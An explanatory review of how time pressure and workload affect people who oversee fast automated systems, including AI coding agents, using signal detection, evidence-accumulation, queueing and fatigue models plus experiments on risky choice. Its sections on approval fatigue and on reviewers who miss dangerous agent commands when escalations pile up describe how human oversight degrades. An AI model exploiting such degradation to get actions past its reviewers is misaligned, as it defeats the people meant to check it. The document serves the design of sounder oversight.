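# How decision tempo shifts human risk tolerance when overseeing fast automated systems

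## What tempo and risk tolerance mean in oversight

In human oversight of an automated system, a machine proposes or takes actions and a person can still stop them. A trading desk oversees algorithms that place orders, an air defence crew oversees a computer that picks targets, and a programmer oversees an AI agent that runs commands on a computer. The machine usually works faster than the person, who often has to keep up with it. The crews of the US Army's Patriot missile batteries, which shot down two allied aircraft in the 2003 war in Iraq, had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution (Cummings, *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, 2006).

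When a machine sets the pace, its overseers may let more harmful actions through because they have become more willing to take risks or because they have become less able to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The two look alike from outside but have different remedies. Overseers who have become more willing to take risks may need different incentives or firmer rules, while those whose judgment has worsened need more time or better information.

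Tempo here means the rate at which a system presents or takes actions that a person has to oversee. The decision window is the time a person has to judge one action before it takes effect or the chance to act passes. A higher tempo usually means a shorter window, but not always. An agent that asks one question an hour and waits five seconds for the answer has a low tempo and a short window. A queue of 400 requests has no deadline on any single item, but a reviewer who must clear it in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

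### Approval mode and veto mode

What happens when the window closes depends on how the designers have arranged the oversight. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, reproduce a scale of ten levels of supervisory control that goes back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At the fifth level the machine carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves. At the sixth it allows the supervisor "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". The fifth is approval mode, in which nothing happens until a person says yes, and the sixth is veto mode, in which the machine acts unless a person stops it. Aviation researchers call them management by consent and management by exception. Writers on AI governance have a looser pair of terms, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out: a person "in the loop" approves each decision, and a person "on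 the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions. (A person "over the loop" only sets objectives and reviews totals, so no single decision has a window at all.)

Approval mode and veto mode are one step apart on the scale, but time pressure has opposite effects in them. If the overseer is still undecided when time runs out, the system blocks the action in approval mode and executes it in veto mode. A shorter window in veto mode therefore lets more harm through even if the overseer hasn't changed. In approval mode, time pressure creates a backlog that the overseer can clear only by answering faster.

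Tempo may also affect which mode people prefer. In *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, the pilots strongly preferred management by consent, mostly because it kept them in control. High time pressure, high workload and low stakes shifted their preference toward management by exception. So a fast pace could increase the harm that gets through even if people judge each action the same way, because under pressure they would rather have the machine go ahead.

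### The acceptance threshold

Risk tolerance needs a measure, and a convenient one is the acceptance threshold: the highest probability of harm at which an overseer still lets an action proceed. A short calculation gives the threshold that would suit a person who wants to keep expected losses low. Suppose that letting a harmful action through costs H, that blocking a harmless one costs B, and that correct decisions cost nothing. The overseer puts the probability of harm at p. Letting the action proceed then has an expected cost of p × H, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

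p × H > (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to p > B / (B + H).

With H = 99 and B = 1, the threshold is 1/100, so the overseer should stop any action with more than a 1% chance of doing harm. If the system speeds up, each needless stop holds up more work. Suppose this raises B to 11. The threshold becomes 11/110, or 10%. The overseer will now allow actions up to ten times as likely to be harmful as before, even though they consider the harm just as bad (H is still 99).

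The threshold would also be 10% if B had stayed at 1 and the overseer had come to care less about the harm, so that H fell from 99 to 9. Telling which change happened requires some knowledge of B or H, because the threshold is the same in both cases.

Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease when a doctor can treat, withhold treatment or order a test. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat at once above the upper one. Between them, the test is worth its risks. Overseers of machines often have a similar middle option, which is to pause and look more closely. Dekker and Woods describe the choice of when to intervene as a trade-off, since waiting improves the assessment but may let the situation deteriorate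 until intervention is difficult or impossible. If the window is short enough, the overseer has no time to look more closely and can only choose whether to intervene.

The formula describes what a cost-minimising overseer would do, but real overseers may not follow it. Some evidence suggests that people do adjust their threshold to the stakes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, cite studies of juries, which require more evidence to convict when the sentence is more severe.

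### Five routes from tempo to accepted harm

Tempo can increase the harm that overseers accept through at least five mechanisms, only one of which is a change in how much people mind it.

That one is a decrease in the weight the overseer gives to harm (H). Cummings argues that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer", a distance that lets people act without adequately considering the consequences. But her argument rests on physical and emotional remoteness, with missiles fired from a thousand miles away as the main example, and speed plays little part in it. Whether a fast pace has the same effect on its own is a separate empirical question.

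Greater losses from delay affect B instead. Dekker and Woods had controllers, pilots and dispatchers work through simulated incidents in a future air traffic system where aircraft mostly choose their own routes. Early intervention appealed to the controllers but was hard to justify, because it reduced airspace throughput. The faster a system runs, the more work tends to pile up during each pause. An overseer who lets more through for this reason may be making the right call, at least if the losses are real and the overseer has estimated them about right.

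Discrimination can also get worse, so that H and B stay the same but the overseer estimates p less accurately. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents in approval mode, each with a hidden conflict in an air traffic control clearance or in how the automation carried it out. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation proceed. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting its actions, which sounds much more like failing to see the danger than being willing to risk it. In the extreme case, an overseer cannot tell harmful actions from safe ones at all. If one action in a hundred is harmful and the threshold is 10%, that overseer will rate every action at 1% and approve them all, even though the threshold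 has not changed.

Under deference, the overseer adopts the machine's judgment in place of their own. Cummings describes a well-documented form of this, automation bias, in which people disregard contradictory information, or never look for it, once a computer has offered a solution. Time pressure could plausibly increase deference. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, an experiment on missile strike planning, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues took as their main hypothesis that people short of time would rely more on the automation to cope with the workload. An overseer who defers completely accepts whatever harm the machine fails to catch, regardless of how high or low their own threshold is.

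A preset limit is a rule, fixed before the event, for what the machine may do, so nobody has to decide in the moment. Examples are a rule of engagement, a cap on trading losses, and a list of forbidden commands. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can approve or block particular tools in advance, and a rule that denies a tool holds in every mode, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. High tempo makes such rules attractive because nobody has time to consider each case. But the rule reflects how much harm its writer was willing to tolerate when writing it, perhaps months earlier and with other cases in mind. Dekker and Woods described a version of this problem in software that flags exceptions for a controller. This moves the decision criterion into the software, which typically flags exceptions too early or too late.

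### Telling leniency from poor sight

Separating these routes in data takes two measurements, which can be made using signal detection theory. Psychologists first developed the theory to study perception, such as whether a listener can hear a faint tone. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) apply it to people who oversee AI.

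An overseer can make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful action the overseer lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless or needed action the overseer blocks. These terms can be confusing in air defence, where the crew judges the machine's proposed shots. A miss there means firing on a friendly aircraft, and a false alarm means holding fire on a real threat. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions the overseer blocks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones the overseer blocks.

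Behind both rates lie two separate things. Discrimination is how well the overseer tells harmful from harmless actions. The criterion is how much evidence of harm the overseer requires before blocking. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models in the overseer's role, explains the pair plainly: discrimination is how far apart flawed and sound work look, and the criterion is where the overseer draws the line between them. The usual measures are

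d-prime = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d-prime of 0 means the overseer cannot tell the two kinds of action apart. A positive c means the overseer leans toward letting actions through. (The sign depends on what counts as "yes". *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses c for a person's general tendency to take or reject AI advice whatever its quality, and there a negative value is the accepting one.)

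Suppose three hypothetical reviewers oversee the same AI agent. Ana works slowly, catches 60% of harmful actions and blocks 5% of harmless ones. Ben and Carla work fast and each catch 30% of harmful actions, but Ben blocks 1% of harmless actions and Carla blocks 12%. The last column of the table assumes that 1% of actions are harmful and that the reviewers correctly judge how strong the evidence is.

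| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d-prime | c | Implied acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (slow) | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 | 3.6% |
| Ben (fast) | 30% | 1% | 1.80 | 1.43 | 12% |
| Carla (fast) | 30% | 12% | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.7% |

Ben can tell harmful actions from harmless ones nearly as well as Ana can, but he has become more permissive. Carla is mainly worse at telling them apart. She stops actions at a 1.7% chance of harm, a lower threshold than Ana's, and still misses far more of the harmful ones. Her c is a little higher than Ana's because c marks a position on the scale of evidence, and Carla's evidence is so weak that a step along that scale barely changes the probability of harm.

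The threshold formula and the criterion are two descriptions of one decision. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the best criterion for any mix of base rates and error costs. In the notation used here, an overseer should block when the evidence is more likely to come from a harmful action than from a harmless one by a factor of at least

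(share harmless / share harmful) × (B / H).

This factor is 1 when one action in a hundred is harmful, H = 99 and B = 1, and it rises to 11 when B rises to 11. For a reviewer who has Ana's d-prime and follows the rule exactly, the catch rate would then fall from 83% to 38% and the false-alarm rate from 17% to a little over 1%, even though the reviewer's values and ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones haven't changed.

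Signal detection measures can identify poorer discrimination, but less weight on harm, more serious consequences of delay, and deference to the machine can all appear as the same rise in c. Distinguishing them requires further information, such as the consequences of a pause or what the machine had recommended. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d-prime is a pure measure of discrimination only if the evidence is normally distributed with equal variance for harmful and harmless actions, an assumption that can't be tested with simple yes-or-no data. In a small sample, the overseer may also block no harmless actions, which makes z infinite unless the analyst applies a correction.

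Even so, the distinction between a changed criterion and poorer discrimination affects which remedies work. Quality inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in the criterion, and that the remedies based on this finding would not work if the cause were poorer discrimination. A changed criterion could also explain approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. That description suggests poorer discrimination, but a reviewer who has come to expect that every request is fine would produce the same record of approvals.

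A catch rate alone cannot settle such cases, since Ben and Carla have the same one. Overall accuracy is little better, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises evaluations of AI decision aids for reporting accuracy and agreement with the AI while missing shifts in the evidence threshold. Yet most data from the field give a catch rate at best, because harmless actions that were needlessly stopped mostly leave no trail, unlike harmful ones that got through. Controlled tests can have the same gap. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, but gives no figure for how many harmless ones they blocked. Their d-prime was about 2, slightly better than Ana's, if they wrongly blocked one harmless command in a thousand, but zero if they wrongly blocked 13.6% of them.

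## What models predict when time per decision shrinks

Formal models are useful because each predicts a particular pattern of errors, which data can contradict. Three kinds are relevant to oversight: models of how a person gathers evidence, models of workload, and models of fatigue.

### Gathering evidence up to a bound

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to test one hypothesis against another without fixing the amount of evidence in advance. His sequential test keeps a running total of how strongly the evidence favours one over the other, and stops when the total reaches an upper or lower bound.

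Suppose a reviewer thinks an action is as likely to be harmful as harmless and checks for warning signs one at a time. Each check gives a warning for two-thirds of harmful actions and one-third of harmless ones, so a warning doubles the odds of harm and a clean result halves them. A reviewer who stops at odds of 8 to 1 in either direction needs seven checks on average and is wrong one time in nine. Stopping at 4 to 1 takes 3.6 checks on average, but the reviewer is wrong one time in five.

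The drift diffusion model is the continuous version of this test, and psychologists use it to describe quick choices between two options. Evidence moves randomly, with an average speed (the drift, a) toward the correct answer and noise of size s. The person answers correctly if the evidence reaches +z first and wrongly if it reaches −z first. Goldfarb, Leonard and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator models*, give general formulas. For a person who starts midway between the bounds, they reduce to

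error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2az/s²))

mean decision time = (z/a) × tanh(az/s²)

(This z is a bound, and has nothing to do with the z that converts proportions in the d-prime formula.)

In this model, a reviewer under time pressure lowers the bound, z. With a = s = 1, halving z from 1 to 0.5 cuts the mean time from 0.76 to 0.23 and raises the error rate from 12% to 27%. If one unit of time is ten seconds, the reviewer takes 2.3 seconds instead of 7.6.

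The bound is the amount of evidence a person waits for before deciding anything, which is different from the acceptance threshold. Lowering the bound makes the reviewer miss more harmful actions and block more harmless ones. Before the change, this reviewer catches 88% of harmful actions and blocks 12% of harmless ones. Afterwards, the reviewer catches 73% and blocks 27%. Sensitivity (d-prime) therefore falls from 2.4 to 1.2, while response bias (c) stays at zero.

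That symmetry depends on the starting point. Most actions that an overseer sees are harmless, so a sensible reviewer starts closer to the "allow" bound. A head start of 0.25 covers a quarter of the distance when the bound is 1, but half of it when the bound is 0.5. With that head start, halving the bound from 1 to 0.5 raises misses from 21% to 54%, but false alarms only from 6.5% to 10%. D-prime falls and c rises from 0.35 to 0.69, even though the reviewer's expectations and values haven't changed, because time pressure leaves less room for evidence to overturn the initial expectation. This is probably the more realistic case for oversight, so a rise in c under time pressure is weak evidence that reviewers care less about harm.

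### When a lower bound is rational

Lowering the bound can be the right response when delay reduces the reward rate, which Goldfarb and colleagues define as the share of correct answers divided by the average time from one decision to the next, including the gap between them. With a = s = 1, the best bound is 1 when the gap is about 4.2 units and 0.5 when it is about 1.4. The best bound is lower for shorter gaps because the same extra thought takes up a larger share of the time per decision.

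A plain reward rate treats a wrong answer as a missed point, which is far too lenient for an overseer who might let through something disastrous. One remedy is to charge for errors directly and choose the bound that minimises

(cost of delay × mean time) + (cost of an error × error rate).

Suppose an error costs as much as 100 units of delay. The best bound is then about 2.6, and the reviewer errs 0.5% of the time. If delay becomes ten times as costly, the best bound falls to about 1.3 and the error rate rises to 6%. (This assumes that misses and false alarms are equally costly and that harmful and harmless actions are equally common.)

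Poor evidence is another reason to decide quickly. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* explains that a person maximising the reward rate should gather little evidence when the signal is very clear, and also when there is no signal, since waiting would teach them nothing. They should take longer when the signal is between these extremes. An overseer who cannot make sense of an agent's commands may therefore be rational to answer at once, although it would be better to make the commands understandable.

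When the time window is fixed, a hasty reviewer can be safer than a careful one in veto mode, because any action still undecided when the window closes is executed. Suppose the window is 0.23 units of time. A reviewer who keeps the bound at 1 leaves about nine in ten actions undecided and catches only about 9% of harmful actions. A reviewer who halves the bound makes more mistakes per decision but reaches far more decisions in time, and catches about 46%. Approval mode blocks undecided actions, so there the careful reviewer lets less harm through but blocks or delays many actions.

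Bounds inferred from real behaviour call for caution because they can depend on the model used. Goldfarb and colleagues analysed data from people who judged the direction of moving dots and could attempt as many trials as they liked in a fixed time. According to the drift diffusion model, they were least cautious on the hardest trials. A rival model, in which evidence for each option builds up in a straight line without noise, gave the opposite result for the same data. The drift diffusion model is also mainly used for very fast choices, as *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* notes. A programmer who reads a shell command and tries to recall what a directory contains is doing something more complicated, so the model's predicted direction of change is more trustworthy than its percentages.

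### Workload and the decision window

Evidence models take the available time as given. In a queue of requests, it follows from the number of arrivals and the number of reviewers:

seconds per action = 3,600 × reviewers / actions per hour.

One reviewer facing 120 actions an hour has 30 seconds for each. At 600 an hour, the same reviewer has six.

Utilisation is the share of time a person is busy, calculated as the arrival rate multiplied by the time each item takes. If a careful check takes 20 seconds, 120 actions an hour keep a reviewer busy 67% of the time. At 600 actions an hour, the work would take 333% of the reviewer's time, and the backlog would grow by 420 actions every hour. Five reviewers would be needed to keep everyone at or below 70%. A lone reviewer could reach 70% only by cutting each check to 4.2 seconds.

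Trouble begins well before 100%, because requests arrive in bunches. For a single reviewer with random arrivals and random checking times, standard queueing theory gives

mean wait = time per check × utilisation / (1 − utilisation).

With 20-second checks, the mean wait is 40 seconds at 67% utilisation and three minutes at 90%. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, applied this model to a remote pilot who makes radio calls for several air taxis, using call times recorded from real pilots. Tripling the number of aircraft from four to twelve raised utilisation from 28% to 80% and the mean wait more than ninefold, from 6 seconds to 56.

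*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Saephan and Sadler add that performance also suffers below 40%, but warn that the best range may depend heavily on the application.

It is less clear how much of this is psychological. Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, trace the mark partly to a 1978 study of air traffic control in which average delays grew rapidly between 65% and 75% utilisation. But the formula above gives much the same result for any server, including a machine that doesn't tire. Over that range, the mean wait rises from 1.9 to 3 times the length of a check. Long delays at 70% are therefore poor evidence that the operator's judgment has deteriorated.

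Lee and colleagues measured errors among 28 people who set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions, working in stretches separated by breaks of 8 to 30 seconds. The probability of an error rose steadily with the share of time people were busy, from about 28% at one-third to about 36% at nine-tenths, with no sudden jump at 70%. But that share also rose the longer people worked after a break, so the effect of being busy is hard to separate from that of going without rest.

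People can also lose track of what needs their attention. Cummings and Mitchell added the resulting delay to a model of how many drones one person can supervise. It cut the predicted number by 36%, even under management by exception, where the drones mostly operate on their own. In an experiment with 74 participants, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that vehicles waited longer for attention when operators were busier (*Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*).

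The number of systems an operator watches may matter independently of their pace. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe an experiment on redirecting cruise missiles in flight. Operators did significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets appeared every four minutes or every two. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people monitored between three and nine simulated self-driving vehicles and flagged those that needed a human driver. They did best with five to seven vehicles. With only three, they tended to micromanage and call for needless interventions. Extra load might therefore reduce false alarms at first, which would look like growing risk tolerance even if the overseer had only stopped micromanaging.

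The workload models predict that busy overseers will make late decisions, but they don't directly predict whether those overseers become more permissive. The effect of a late decision depends on the mode of oversight. An overseer can avoid lateness by doing each check less thoroughly. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) models an operator who can handle a task at high fidelity, looking into its details, or at lower fidelity to save time. An operator who chooses the quicker option is in effect lowering the bound in the evidence model, so that model's predictions then apply.

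### The reviewer who tires

In the models so far, a rested reviewer with enough time does as well on the three-hundredth request as on the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption for people who approve the actions of AI agents. An automated guard gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions run and escalates the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer catches an escalated dangerous action with probability

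r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of requests already reviewed and C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, catches half of the dangerous actions by the fiftieth and only a fifth from the sixty-fifth on.

If the guard escalates too few actions, dangerous ones run unseen, but if it escalates too many, the dangerous ones reach a reviewer who has stopped looking. Turan simulated this with 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to classify. With a capacity of 25, the best policy escalated 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When the guard escalated everything, 57% got through. Doubling the capacity to 50 lowered the share that got through to 22% under the best policy and 39% under full escalation.

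Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue. If the reviewer caught a constant share of dangerous actions, however small, escalating one more action could never make things worse. Turan chose the slope of 0.02 and the floor of 0.2 without measuring them in people, so the simulation cannot show whether real reviewers reach a point where further escalation does harm, or where that point lies.

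Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to research on learning to defer, in which an AI system learns which cases to decide itself and which to hand to a person. Most such systems treat the person's accuracy as constant. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built one called FALCON that counts the cases it hands over. In their model, accuracy rises as the person warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a floor. In one example curve for a 200-image session, the person starts at 90% accuracy, peaks at 100% after ten images, falls to 85% after 75 and ends near 70%.

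In tests by Zhang and colleagues, FALCON classified images more accurately than rival systems, but they simulated the human half of each team from the same kind of curve that FALCON had trained on. They took the curve's shape from the psychology of fatigue and drew its parameters at random from ranges they had set. They did not fit it to any reviewer's record. They do cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 was typical. Either fatigue or haste could explain that error, because reading three times as many cases in a day also leaves less time for each.

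The two fatigue models also differ in the kind of error a tired person makes. In Turan's model, the reviewer rubber-stamps actions, so dangerous ones get through but harmless ones are never wrongly blocked. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the person picks a wrong label at random, which would produce errors in both directions if the choice were between allowing and blocking.

Both models use the number of requests but not their speed. Neither includes recovery during a session, so in Turan's formula 65 requests tire a reviewer equally whether they take ten minutes or all day. *Scheduling a Human Channel* (2018) instead models the operator's load as rising during work and falling during idle time, with performance suffering if the load is too high or too low. Under this model, a slow stream of requests would leave time to recover. The air traffic experiment by Lee and colleagues fits this model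 better, since errors did not build up over trials of up to 20 minutes, though fatigue might still build up over a longer shift.

### Where the predictions differ

The table sets out what each model predicts for an overseer whose values stay the same.

| Model | Predicted change in choices | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence gathering, neutral start | Noisier, with more misses and more false alarms | Time per decision |
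| Evidence gathering, head start toward "allow" | Noisier and more permissive | Time per decision and prior expectation |
| Workload | Later, or noisier if the overseer hurries | Arrival rate × time per check |
| Fatigue, Turan | More permissive | Number of requests |
| Fatigue, Zhang and colleagues | Noisier | Number of requests |

More harm gets through in every row, at least in veto mode, but the overseer never comes to care less about it. To show that tempo changes people's attitude to harm, a study would therefore have to find a rise in c that remains after accounting for prior expectations, the drawbacks of delay and the number of requests already answered.

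An experiment could separate the effect of speed from the effect of the number of requests by giving one group 120 requests over an hour and another group the same 120 over twelve minutes, a rate of 600 an hour. Turan's formula predicts identical results, with both groups catching only a fifth of dangerous actions in the second half. The evidence and workload models predict that the fast group will do worse from the start. A third group could work at the slow pace for five hours. The evidence and workload models predict no decline in this group's accuracy, while both fatigue models predict that it will fall early in the session and stay low.

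## Experiments on risk taking under time pressure

A hurried overseer can let more harm through without becoming more tolerant of it. Psychologists and economists have also studied whether hurry changes tolerance, mostly through experiments with gambles.

To study time pressure, experimenters give some subjects only a few seconds to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. In a typical choice, a student can take €10 for sure or toss a coin for €20 or nothing. Both have an expected value (average payoff over many tries) of €10, so someone who usually takes the sure money is risk averse and someone who usually tosses the coin is risk seeking. Other choices involve losses, such as a sure loss of €10 against a coin toss to lose €20 or nothing. According to prospect theory, an influential account of such choices by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people tend to avoid risk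 when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose.

### Forty years of conflicting results

Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, combined 213 effects from 83 papers, which together covered 65,574 people. Time pressure increased risk taking in 38.5% of the effects and reduced it in 61.5%, or about 82 against 131. (Consumer Researcher's summary of the paper has these two percentages the wrong way round. Belli's page at the University of Melbourne agrees with the journal abstract.)

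If anything, time pressure more often makes people cautious. But counting how many experiments point each way gives a tiny effect the same weight as a large one, and the mixed results suggest that the effect depends on the experiment. Belli and colleagues therefore looked for features of the experiments that could explain why the results differed.

The effect of time pressure on risk taking depended on how the experimenters created the pressure. Some compared a time limit with no limit (an absolute constraint), while others compared a tight limit with a looser one (a relative constraint). Absolute constraints led to more risk taking than relative ones. According to Consumer Researcher, people who go from mild to severe pressure adapt by relying more on negative information. An overseer whose already fast system speeds up further is closer to the relative case, which suggests the overseer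 would become more cautious.

Subjects also took less risk under pressure when they read the odds in a description than when they learned them by trial and error, and less when the outcomes were losses than when they were gains. Risk taking was lower in studies where people chose between specific options than in studies of their attitude toward risk. These comparisons are between experiments that may have differed in other ways, so those other differences could explain any of these results.

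### Gains and losses under a deadline

Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2011), in *Tempus Fugit*, gave some of their 176 Amsterdam students four seconds for each choice and the rest a minute. The one-minute limit put little pressure on students, who typically answered in about six seconds. Time pressure made no difference to how often students gambled when the alternative was a sure gain of the same expected value. When the alternative was a sure loss, students under time pressure gambled 40% of the time and the others 53%. The version they published in 2013 reports the same pattern across two experiments.

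When choices mixed gains and losses, time pressure made the same students bolder in some cases and more timid in others. In some choices, one gamble could only lose, while the other lost more on average but offered some chance of a gain. Hurried students chose the possible gain about 25 percentage points more often than unhurried ones. In other choices, one gamble could only win, while the other won more on average but might lose. There, hurried students avoided the possible loss about 17 percentage points more often. Kocher and colleagues suggest that hurried people concentrate on whether they will at least break even.

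Showing students the expected value of each gamble on the screen helped only partly. Those who saw it took the bad bet with a chance of a gain 10% of the time without time pressure and 41% of the time under pressure.

Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, found nearly the opposite for losses in four experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. Hurried subjects had seven seconds to choose between a sure sum and an even chance of a larger sum or nothing. Most of the others had to wait before answering, for seven seconds in Sweden and the United States and 20 in Austria. The hurried subjects gambled more on losses in all four experiments and less on gains in three. In the United States, hurried subjects gambled on 63% of losses, against 54% for those who had to wait. The American result fits poorly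 with a cultural pattern in the meta-analysis, in which time pressure makes people in countries like the United States less inclined to gamble on losses.

The forced wait probably explains much of this. In the second Austrian experiment, a group with no time limit gambled on 45% of losses, the same as the hurried group. The group that had to wait 20 seconds gambled on 40%, so waiting had made people more cautious, but hurrying had not made them bolder. The seven-second limit may also have been fairly mild pressure, since the unhurried students in Amsterdam usually needed only six seconds for a similar choice.

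Wegier and Spaniol (2015), in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description*, based each student's time limit on their practice times. When 40 students read the odds, time pressure made them gamble less on losses. They seemed to gamble more on gains, but that difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, 49 students learned the odds by pressing a button to draw sample outcomes. Those under time pressure drew about nine samples per choice, compared with about 13 for the others, but both groups took a similar amount of risk overall. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

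The table shows how often people took the gamble, first without the time limit and then with it.

| Experiment | Time limit | Compared with | Gambles on gains | Gambles on losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kocher and colleagues, 2011 | 4 seconds | 60 seconds | 26% → 28% | 53% → 40% |
| Kirchler and colleagues, all four experiments | 7 seconds | Forced wait | 67% → 61% | 46% → 53% |
| Kirchler and colleagues, second Austrian experiment | 7 seconds | No limit | 64% → 60% | 45% → 45% |
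| Wegier and Spaniol, odds described | Set for each person | No limit | 34% → 40% | 38% → 32% |

Time pressure increased gambling on losses only when compared with a forced wait. Compared with ordinary, unhurried choice, it either reduced such gambling or had no effect.

Other work adds to the disagreement. Saqib and Chan, in *Time pressure reverses risk preferences* (2015), proposed that people under time pressure seek risk for gains and avoid it for losses because the most extreme outcome stands out most to them. Guo, Trueblood and Diederich, in *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision Making* (2017), found that time pressure strengthens framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are worded as gains or as losses. Roberts and colleagues replicated that result in 2021 and attributed it to the information people look at when time is short.

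### Random choice can look like a taste for risk

Time pressure can change people's choices without changing their preferences. Suppose someone takes a gamble 36% of the time when unhurried. If time pressure makes their choices more random, that rate moves toward 50%, and they appear more willing to take risks. Someone who starts at 64% also moves toward 50%, but appears more cautious. The same increase in randomness can therefore produce opposite results in two experiments if one offers more attractive gambles.

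Olschewski and Rieskamp, in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking* (2021), used a model that separates noise from preference. It gives each gamble a utility, U:

U = expected value + β × standard deviation

A negative β means that the person dislikes risk. The chance of choosing the riskier gamble is then

Φ((U of riskier gamble − U of safer gamble) / θ)

where θ is the amount of noise and Φ turns a distance in standard deviations back into a proportion, the reverse of z in the d-prime formula.

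In their first experiment, 43 students in Basel chose between pairs of gambles with a limit of either 30 seconds or two seconds. The share of risky choices rose from 36% under the longer limit to 40% under the shorter one. The estimate of β barely changed, but θ roughly doubled, from 0.15 to 0.32. With those values of θ and the same taste for risk, a student who prefers the safer gamble by 0.05 units of utility would pick the riskier one 37% of the time under the longer limit and 44% under the shorter one.

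A second experiment, with 60 students, included pairs in which one gamble was better than the other whatever a person's attitude to risk. Under time pressure, students chose the worse gamble more often, both when it was the riskier one (10% of the time, compared with 3% without pressure) and when it was the safer one (22%, compared with 17%).

A few hurried students may also have switched to a cruder method, comparing the gambles one outcome at a time and usually starting with the worst. In the first experiment, the estimated share of students who chose this way rose from 4% to 23% under time pressure. The second experiment gave less clear evidence of the same shift.

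Two seconds is an extreme limit. In a pretest, people needed 1.8 seconds to decide which of two sure amounts was larger, so some of the noise may come from subjects who had not finished reading. Noise can't easily explain the Amsterdam result for losses, where the share of gambles fell from 53% to 40%, because random choice would have moved the share toward 50% but not below it. Kirchler and colleagues estimated noise and preference separately. Their hurried subjects chose more erratically, but they were also more willing to take risks with losses than the subjects who had to wait.

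In oversight, extra noise would appear as poorer discrimination, with more misses and more false alarms, much as the evidence-gathering models predict.

### The people who run out of time

Leaving out subjects who miss the deadline can distort an experiment's result. Kocher, Schindler and colleagues (2018), in *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects*, measured this problem by having 379 people in Munich make similar choices with and without time pressure. The timed choices came in two batches of 12, and subjects could divide the time within a batch as they liked. Ninety people left at least one batch unfinished.

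These 90 had made better decisions without time pressure, choosing options with a higher expected value. They spent 324 seconds on the untimed choices, against 221 for everyone else, and took bad bets with a chance of a gain 47% of the time, against 61%. Under pressure they started well but spent too long on the early choices. They ended up far behind because every unanswered choice counted as the worst possible outcome.

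Excluding subjects who finished late can make time pressure appear to have an effect when it has almost none. Across all 379 people, the share of bad bets with a chance of a gain was 57.4% without pressure and 57.8% with it, counting only the choices they made. Among those who finished on time, the share under pressure was 60.8%. Comparing that group with everyone in the condition without pressure would show an increase of more than three points, nearly all of it due to excluding the late subjects.

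Kocher, Schindler and colleagues also reviewed 15 earlier studies of time pressure and risk. They judged only one, by Busemeyer in 1985, to be clearly free of both this selection problem and the opposite problem, a time limit too loose to matter. Records of real oversight can have the same selection problem if they include only the requests that people answered in time.

### A fast pace without a deadline

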